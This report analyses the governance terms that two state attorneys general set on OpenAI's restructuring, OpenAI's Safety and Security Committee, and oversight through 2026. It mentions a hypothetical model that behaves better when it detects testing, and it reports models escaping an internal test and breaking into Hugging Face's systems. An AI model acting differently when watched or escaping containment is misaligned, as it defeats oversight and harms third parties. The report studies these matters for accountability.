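Jennings also gets advance notice of significant governance changes. The notice period is 21 days, according to Not For Private Gain's comparison of the two states' documents, and it applies before the nonprofit agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the PBC or weaker Class N rights. This gives her time to go to court but doesn't let her veto the change.

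### The safety duty and the committee

The remaining three commitments concern safety, and Not For Private Gain thought they included the most important thing the attorneys general won.

Under the terms that the Delaware Department of Justice announced, OpenAI's directors must decide safety and security issues on the mission alone. They may not weigh stockholders' finances or anything else, as a PBC's directors usually would. This clause is in the PBC's certificate of incorporation and relies on a section of Delaware's corporation law that lets a certificate change the usual rules on how a board runs a company.

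The nonprofit can enforce the clause by firing directors. Whitmer thought the clause also made a stockholder lawsuit more likely to succeed, but it is not obvious who would bring one. The plaintiffs would be investors with at least $10 billion at stake, asking a judge to make the company give less weight to their financial interests. The nonprofit owns enough shares to sue, but firing the directors would be quicker.

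The Safety and Security Committee stays with the nonprofit. It reviews how OpenAI develops and deploys models, and it can require the company to reduce risks, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems". OpenAI had this committee before the deal, so the main change is that the company can no longer quietly move it under the PBC. The 2024 plan did not mention any safety role for the nonprofit. California's memorandum requires a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security. The nonprofit could sue to enforce that contract, and the attorneys general could sue if the nonprofit's directors let the PBC ignore it.

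The committee's chair must sit on the nonprofit's board and not on the PBC's. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, remained chair. He can attend every PBC board and committee meeting but cannot vote. He receives everything the PBC's directors regularly receive, plus anything else they see about safety. If the PBC shut him out of a meeting, he could tell the nonprofit or either attorney general, and they could object.

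### An example: a model that passes its tests

Suppose OpenAI wants to release a new model, and it passes the staff's tests under the company's own risk thresholds. The committee's members are still worried, perhaps because the model seems to behave better when it can tell it is being tested.

OpenAI's management or the PBC's board could hold the model back. If the board treated the decision as a safety matter, it would have to consider only the mission. The committee can halt a release without the agreement of either, "even where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release", so OpenAI could not object that the model had met those thresholds. Kolter could raise the alarm at PBC board meetings, but the power to halt a release belongs to the committee, not to him personally. Jennings would need a judge to order a halt.

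The committee must also base its decision on the mission alone. It could not justify releasing the model by pointing to $2 billion in lost sales from a delay, but it could probably argue that a delay would hand the lead to a more reckless company, since that concerns whether AGI benefits humanity. This leaves a fairly large gap, because almost any commercial reason for speed can be restated as a reason why the world is better off with OpenAI in front, and people who work at OpenAI tend to believe that it is.

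Now suppose the committee halts the release and the PBC's board disagrees. The board cannot simply outvote the committee. It has two better options:

- It could argue that the worry is not really about safety or security, so the committee has no say. Neither attorney general's published terms define those words, beyond including everything the committee's members do in that role. This favours the committee, but the contract that sets out its approval right is not public.
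- It could try to change the committee. The nonprofit's board set out the committee's powers in a written consent in September 2024, which is also not public, and could presumably amend them. It would have to tell California before any material change to the committee's authority. The published terms do not require notice if it only replaces some members.

If the PBC released the model anyway, the nonprofit could sue for breach of contract and fire the PBC's directors. If the nonprofit did neither, Jennings could sue its directors for failing in their duty. But she is entitled to advance notice of governance changes, not of model releases, so she might learn of the dispute from the news, when people were already using the model.

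In November 2025 the committee's members were Kolter, Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, and all of them except Kolter also sat on the PBC's board. A fight between the committee and the board is therefore somewhat artificial, and the more likely failure is that nobody calls for a halt.

### California's memorandum

Bonta's office put its terms in a memorandum of understanding dated 27 October, which OpenAI's deputy general counsel also signed. Not For Private Gain's comparison matches nearly all of the memorandum to paragraphs in Jennings's Statement, including several that she left out of her announcement. Both documents require a majority of independent directors on the PBC's board, a public report on the mission at least once a year, regular meetings with the attorneys general and annual training for people who sit on both boards.

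Three terms are in California's document only:

- OpenAI keeps the headquarters of both the nonprofit and the PBC in California.
- The nonprofit acknowledges that it holds charitable assets in California, and must carry out its charitable purpose.
- The nonprofit gives 21 days' notice before it agrees to move either headquarters out of the state.

Bonta highlighted the first of these in the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), but the directors' duties under Delaware law take precedence over the promise. The comparison shows no commitment that only Jennings obtained.

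Both documents also have a surprisingly weak paragraph on teenagers. Jennings and Bonta had told OpenAI in September that its safeguards had not worked, and Bonta said after the deal that his "top priority is, and always will be, protecting our kids", as quoted in Claims Journal (2026). Yet in the memorandum OpenAI agrees only to "continue to undertake measures to mitigate risks to teens and others", a commitment that would be difficult to breach by accident.

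California's memorandum is easier to enforce as a contract. It sends disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco and ends only if both sides agree in writing. Bonta's promise not to object also depends on OpenAI having given him accurate information and left out nothing material. But the memorandum sets no penalty for a breach, and Jennings's announcement does not mention one.

### Objections and replies

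Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation, who belongs to the EyesOnOpenAI coalition, objected that the same people can serve on both the nonprofit and for-profit boards. "There's a bazillion conflicts of interest here," she told CalMatters. Weissman called the nonprofit's control illusory because, he told The Philadelphia Inquirer, he saw "no evidence of the nonprofit ever imposing its values on the for-profit". Altman's firing in 2023 is a counterexample, but his quick return tends to support Weissman's view.

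Taylor, the nonprofit's chair, replied that it "remains in control". Jennings could have given a better reply, that a director who sits on both boards still owes the nonprofit a duty to put its mission first, and that she can enforce this duty. But she would have to show which board the director was serving when he made a decision. Not For Private Gain doubted that even conscientious directors could keep the two roles apart. It added that if they were mainly loyal to the PBC, their power over its board would mostly protect them from big shareholders such as Microsoft.

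The conditions do little about this. They provide for annual training, which will not turn a businessman into an independent safety regulator, and for only one more separate director. Steven Adler, who used to lead a product safety team at OpenAI, wanted the committee to be more independent. Whitmer thought its members were quite a good group but worried about relying on "four volunteer corporate directors" without staff of their own. Robert Bartlett, a professor of law and business at Stanford, said the committee was meant to have a "pretty active role" under the deal but that much would depend on its members.

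Rose Chan Loui and Jill Horwitz, who both work on nonprofit law at UCLA, had written an earlier commentary for Bloomberg Law, apparently about the original plan. They said the nonprofit should receive fair market value, become independent of OpenAI and keep its purpose of ensuring that AGI benefits humanity. The October terms clearly meet the last requirement. Outsiders cannot check the first without Jennings's valuation. The terms mostly fail on independence, partly because she chose to keep the nonprofit in charge of the business, and an organisation cannot be fully separate from a company it controls.

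Critics also objected to the scope of the mission-only duty. Not For Private Gain regretted that it does not explicitly cover lobbying. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, expected OpenAI to argue that pricing, partnerships and the timing of releases were not safety issues. The committee's power to halt a release makes that argument harder to make about timing. But a decision to lobby against a safety law could do more harm than any one model, and under the published terms the PBC's directors may weigh profits when making that decision.

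The biggest gap concerns AGI. OpenAI had reserved AGI for the nonprofit to govern, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology excluded it. Under a new agreement, Microsoft keeps some commercial rights through 2032, even after AGI. The nonprofit can still object on safety grounds, but it has lost the right to decide whether anyone should sell AGI. Whitmer called this a "poignant loss". Not For Private Gain, for which he also writes, conceded that such a right would be hard to reconcile with OpenAI's plans to sell shares to the public.

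The conditions state no penalty, but a judge can still order a company to honour an agreement or remove a disloyal director, and a fine would not deter a company worth $500 billion. Proof is a harder problem, because directors seldom write down that they ignored a danger to make money, and Delaware's courts usually defer to directors who seem loyal and careful. Not For Private Gain therefore hoped that the attorneys general would make the committee record its reasons when it decides on a release, but the published terms do not require this.

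Some of OpenAI's fiercest critics thought that Jennings and Bonta had done fairly well on control. In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was disgusted by the financial terms but "reasonably happy" with the control rights, if they lasted. He doubted that Jennings would ever sue. Whitmer said the outcome was better than the 2024 plan but "a bad deal compared to what OpenAI should have been". Jennings could have held out for the old structure, but she would have had to defend that position in a court that might well have treated the restructuring as a business decision.

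Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, said "the AGs cannot sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct through a hastily arranged deal," according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025). The word "hastily" is hard to defend because Jennings had been reviewing OpenAI's plans for more than a year, and the revised plan for nearly six months. But Toberoff was right that an attorney general's decision not to object does not make a deal lawful. California's memorandum states that it does not determine anyone's rights in other litigation, and Musk's lawsuit was still heading for trial.

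## Oversight since the decision, November 2025 to December 2026

In June 2026, while running for a third term, Jennings said of her conditions in an interview with the Washington Blade, "We achieved a far superior result, because we are in the boardroom." She said that three independent directors "report to us several times a year" and that her office could take action against OpenAI if it fell short. According to the Blade, she and Bonta had appointed the three directors.

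That last detail does not fit the published terms. Only the nonprofit can appoint the PBC's directors, and nothing in the October announcement (Delaware Attorney General, 2025) gives Jennings a seat on either board. But OpenAI's leaders did agree to meet both attorneys general regularly, so reports several times a year are plausible. "In the boardroom" is probably a figure of speech for those meetings.

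The number three is also hard to explain, and Jennings gave no names. OpenAI had promised that at least two directors would sit only on the nonprofit's board, but in June only Zico Kolter did. If she meant directors who were not managers, there were more than three, because Altman was the only manager on either board. She may have meant the PBC's three committees of independent directors, which the agreements also require, or Kolter's three colleagues on the Safety and Security Committee. If her informants sit on both boards, they are a weaker check on the company than she implied.

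OpenAI filled the second separate seat fairly late. In July the OpenAI Foundation announced two new directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, but both also joined the PBC's board. By 9 September it had announced a third, Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI and helped develop the technique of training AI on human feedback. That announcement mentioned only the nonprofit's board and tied the appointment to the commitments made in the two attorneys general's reviews. So Christiano is almost certainly the second separate director, and OpenAI met the 28 October deadline about seven weeks early.

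Christiano is a better choice than critics had reason to expect. They had worried about businesspeople acting as part-time safety regulators, and he has spent much of his career on AI safety. But he and Kolter are still heavily outnumbered on the nonprofit's board. Inside Philanthropy reported in August that every other director also had a vote on the company's board.

### The April letter and Musk's trial

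On 6 April 2026, a few weeks before Musk's case went to trial, OpenAI asked Jennings and Bonta to investigate him. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote that Musk had repeatedly tried to "wrest control of the nonprofit for his personal gain", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026). In the letter, Kwon also accused Musk of "improper and anti-competitive behavior".

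Part of this was reasonable to send to a charity regulator, since an attorney general should want to know if an outsider is improperly trying to get hold of a charity's assets. But Musk had not been on the nonprofit's board for eight years, and a complaint about unfair competition between two AI companies has little to do with charity law. Musk's lawyer had tried something similar in 2025 by requesting an auction. Each side wanted the attorneys general as allies against the other, and Jennings had good reason to be wary of both.

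Musk's lawsuit put Jennings's decision at risk because his lawyer had promised to ask the court to undo the deal she had cleared. In September 2026 the deal was still in place. Not For Private Gain found in an update that month that the nonprofit still held its special shares and its power over the PBC's directors, and that nobody had amended the PBC's certificate.

OpenAI's directors also testified publicly under oath at the trial, which they had not done in Jennings's review. Kolter testified that the Safety and Security Committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models" and had caused other delays by asking for more data before its final review. He said nobody had pushed back.

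Kolter's testimony is the best public evidence that the safety conditions have an effect. The obvious fear was that a committee of part-time directors would never say no, and it had at least delayed some models. But Kolter did not say which models, for how long or why. The committee also predates the October 2025 deal, so some of the delays may too.

Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, was less reassuring. When a lawyer asked him whether the nonprofit had staff working on AI safety research, he answered that the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". This was accurate about research, because the nonprofit has no laboratory, but it left out the job that Jennings and Bonta had spent a year negotiating to preserve for the nonprofit.

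### Compliance with the conditions

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. Not For Private Gain called the breach the new structure's most significant test so far. Its September update rated OpenAI's compliance with twenty terms of the two agreements, eighteen of which appear in Jennings's Statement.

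| Rating | Terms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | Nonprofit control of the PBC; the committee's power to halt releases |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | Meetings with the attorneys general; training for directors on both boards |
| Partially compliant | 1 | Reducing risks to teenagers |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Mission-only safety decisions; staff and resources for the nonprofit; an independent majority on the PBC's board |
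| Uncertain or not yet due | 3 | The second separate director; the first public report on the mission |

For the eight terms labeled "presumed," the group had seen no sign of a breach and little or no proof of compliance. Outsiders could confirm only a quarter of the list. Jennings presumably knows more from her meetings, but she has not published what she learns.

The rating for mission-only safety decisions looks too harsh on the public evidence. The duty governs how the PBC's directors make decisions. A model's escape from a test shows that the containment was bad, but it doesn't show that a director put money ahead of safety.

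Still, OpenAI has to explain why it continued testing after two warnings. On 27 June its staff linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the models crashed an internal server, and three days later OpenAI resumed the tests. If directors approved the restart because a delay would cost money, they broke the duty. If nobody told them about the crash, they may have kept to the duty, but the committee would have lacked the information it needs to do its job. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing its investigation of the incident, but has not said whether the committee knew about the earlier warnings.

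The incident also exposed a limit in what the attorneys general won. The committee's clearest power is to stop a release, but the incident began in an internal test. The committee's remit also covers the development of models, so it could have asked how OpenAI contained them. But part-time directors would need someone to tell them to ask that, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff for overseeing the PBC. The nonprofit also had no chief executive.

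The nonprofit has been quicker to hire staff for grantmaking than for oversight, although it made its first full-time hires only in March 2026. It then said it would spend at least $1 billion over the next year. That is about 0.5% of its roughly $200 billion stake, while a private foundation would have to pay out 5%. Shares in a company that has not gone public are hard to turn into cash, so the slow start on grants is easier to excuse than the lack of oversight staff.

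OpenAI has also not kept its written safety rules up to date with its new structure. Its Preparedness Framework sets out how it decides whether a model is safe to release, and OpenAI says it will review the framework at least once a year. By September 2026 it had not updated the framework since April 2025, though in August it had promised an update. The framework therefore did not mention the committee's power to stop a release. It also set out no safeguards for models with "critical" abilities, even though OpenAI had by then put its next model, Astra, in that category for hacking.

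In May OpenAI had also published a narrower Frontier Governance Framework to comply with Californian and European law. California can penalise OpenAI for breaking this framework, which mostly covers models that people outside the company use. This makes the October 2025 terms more valuable, because the committee can demand more than either framework requires.

The independence of the PBC's board is harder to judge. Altman is the only director who works for the company, so a majority is independent by a narrow definition. But Vélez and Vince both run banks that OpenAI features on its website as customers. Buying ChatGPT subscriptions doesn't put them under Altman's control, but it makes them less than ideal choices for directors who may have to delay a product.

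OpenAI's planned public share sale is likely to matter more. The company filed confidentially with the securities regulator on 8 June at a valuation of about $852 billion, according to Forkast. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that the nonprofit's special shares and the committee's contract will survive the sale. OpenAI would have to give Jennings 21 days' notice of any plan to weaken the rights attached to those shares.

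OpenAI has also proposed that AI companies each give the federal government a 5% stake. It has not said whether its own share would come from new stock or from the nonprofit's holding. At June's valuation, 5% of OpenAI is worth about $43 billion. If the stake came from the nonprofit's holding, Jennings would have a standard reason to object, because a charity would be covering a cost for its business partners.

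### The 2026 election

Jennings had to defend the review to voters in a Democratic primary. Her main challenger was Dwayne Bensing, a civil rights lawyer who thought she had been too soft on companies. He argued that OpenAI's new structure offered less protection from dangerous AI than the old one, and that Altman "did not do that to advance the public's interest".

Jennings's campaign manager, Carter Gramiak, pointed to the PBC's duty on safety and the nonprofit's continued control. "That doesn't happen without her," he told Karl Baker of Spotlight Delaware. *AI money floods into Delaware's race for AG* (Baker, 2026) reports that Gramiak said the duty guarantees safety, but no legal duty can do that. Bensing was right that the old structure was stricter on paper, since it put the mission first in every decision. Gramiak's better point was that without Jennings, OpenAI might have ended up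 with the 2024 plan, which was weaker than both the old structure and the one she allowed.

The argument intensified in August, when a group called the Statehouse Fund launched a $500,000 campaign for Jennings. It had received $525,000 from Public First Action, a national group that supports AI regulation. Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, had given Public First Action $40 million since February. The $500,000 was more than Jennings's own campaign had spent or saved that year, and four times what Bensing had. The advertisements were about her lawsuits against the Trump administration and do not appear to have mentioned AI.

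Bensing accused Jennings of "cozying up" to companies she should regulate. Gramiak called this "cornball rhetoric" and the Statehouse Fund "a pro-regulation group". Anthropic said that its donations were for education and policy work and could not be used to influence any candidate's election. Bensing asked why it had not then chosen a charity that stays out of politics. Public First Action does not have to name its donors, so the $525,000 may have come from someone else, but an organisation can easily move money around internally.

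The money arrived ten months after Jennings cleared the restructuring, which rules out the most serious version of the charge. Her position has since become awkward, because any action she takes against OpenAI would help a competitor that had funded her supporters, and OpenAI could raise this at any time. There is no evidence that the money has affected her work.

A second group, the Justice For All PAC, was spending about $150,000 on her behalf. Its largest early donor, the Wilmington lawyer Michael Houghton, had done legal work for OpenAI. Houghton said that he had known Jennings for over 25 years, had played no part in the restructuring talks, and had received no money from OpenAI for the group. People with ties to both companies therefore backed her, which somewhat weakens any suspicion that one of the companies had bought her favor.

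Jennings easily won the Democratic primary on 15 September (Bouthier, 2026, *Jennings easily wins Democratic primary for Attorney General*). Patty Rickman, the third candidate in the primary, had complained that the row over AI money was a distraction from everyday problems. In November Jennings faced Dave Graham, an Army veteran who had entered the race for the Republicans in late August. Democrats won every statewide office, so she kept her job (Baker, 2026, *Democrats sweep statewide elected seats; Republicans search for answers*). They had done the same in every election since 2016, so the result is not good evidence of voters' views on OpenAI.

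### The subpoenas

On 2 November, the day before the general election, Baker (2026) reported in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* that Jennings was investigating OpenAI, whose restructuring she had cleared a year earlier. Her department had served the company with an investigative subpoena after the Hugging Face hack.

The subpoena lets Jennings demand OpenAI's records, which the October 2025 terms do not. In a regular meeting, the company's leaders can largely decide what to bring and how to describe it. Her use of a subpoena suggests that she wanted more than the company's own account.

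As the charity's regulator, Jennings could use those records to find out whether the nonprofit's directors knew about the warnings before the hack, whether the committee had the staff and information it was owed, and whether anyone on the PBC's board weighed the drawbacks of stopping the tests. Only she and Bonta are in a position to do this. Alternatively, she could treat the hack as a consumer protection matter, as officials in other states can, and use the records to look for false statements about safety.

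Bonta acted about two months earlier. He opened an investigation in September and issued a subpoena at the start of October for more details about the security of OpenAI's models and the risks they pose, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. He told Politico that his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). He also said that he was watching whether the AI industry complied with state law on consumer protection, competition, data security, privacy and civil rights. He did not list charity law, presumably because almost no other AI company is controlled by a charity.

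California's law for large AI developers did not cover the incident. Since January 2026, it has required the largest developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explained that this duty applies only when an incident kills or injures someone or causes catastrophic harm, and that it excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. These definitions did not restrict Jennings and Bonta when they asked how the nonprofit was overseeing its company.

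### Charity law and the alternatives

Other states have pursued OpenAI under consumer protection laws. In June 2026 Florida's Attorney General sued under the state's law on unfair and deceptive trade practices. The Attorney General also called OpenAI's conduct a public nuisance and sought to hold Altman personally liable. The same month, a coalition of 42 attorneys general began investigating user safety, data practices and child protection, according to Stan's *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (2026). OpenAI told the Associated Press that it would respond "constructively", according to PBS's *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026).

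After the Hugging Face hack, Iowa led 15 states in demanding an explanation from OpenAI. The Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026) accused the company of a "complete lack of oversight". All 15 states had Republican attorneys general, and Delaware was not among them. Alabama, one of the 15, then sent its own subpoena under its consumer protection law, listing the OpenAI Foundation among those that must respond (Alabama Attorney General, 2026). A state can therefore seek the nonprofit's papers without relying on charity law, but Alabama could not use its consumer law to ask a judge to remove directors who had neglected their duty to humanity.

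That difference is the main argument for charity review. Consumer law protects customers whom a business has misled or treated unfairly, but the victim of the July hack was another technology company. An attorney general who relies on charity law can act when directors are careless with the mission, even if no customer has lost money. She can also change how a company is run before anything goes wrong. Jennings and Bonta used a negotiation to keep in place a committee that can halt an OpenAI release, which no consumer protection case has given the company.

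This oversight also required no new law. The duties of a charity's directors existed long before OpenAI, and its founders accepted them voluntarily. Legislatures are slow, and AI companies lobby them. KQED reported that California passed its AI law only after softening it to overcome the industry's resistance.

Unfortunately, the method works only on OpenAI. Not For Private Gain noted that models made by Anthropic and Meta had also got into other organisations' systems during testing. No charity controls either company, so Jennings could not have asked a nonprofit's directors what they had done about the incidents. If the danger comes from AI in general, a regulator that can reach only OpenAI may slow that company down while other developers carry on.

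Jennings's bargaining power was greatest while OpenAI needed her to clear a deal. Since then she has had to rely on meetings, subpoenas and the threat of a lawsuit. A new transaction, possibly the share sale, could restore some of that power, but she cannot choose its timing.

Jennings is a former murder prosecutor, and few people in her office can know much about testing AI models, but the agreements let the attorneys general hire experts at the nonprofit's expense, just as she hired bankers to examine the price in 2025. The attorneys general will need these experts because a charity's directors can be wrong even when they are honest and diligent. If the committee had looked carefully at the July tests and approved them, Jennings would probably have no case, and the models would still have escaped.

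OpenAI's experience also gives people starting AI companies a reason not to create a charity. Because its founders chose one in 2015, OpenAI spent a year negotiating with two attorneys general and now faces investigations by both. The founders most likely to be deterred are those who would have wanted the public to have a claim on their company.
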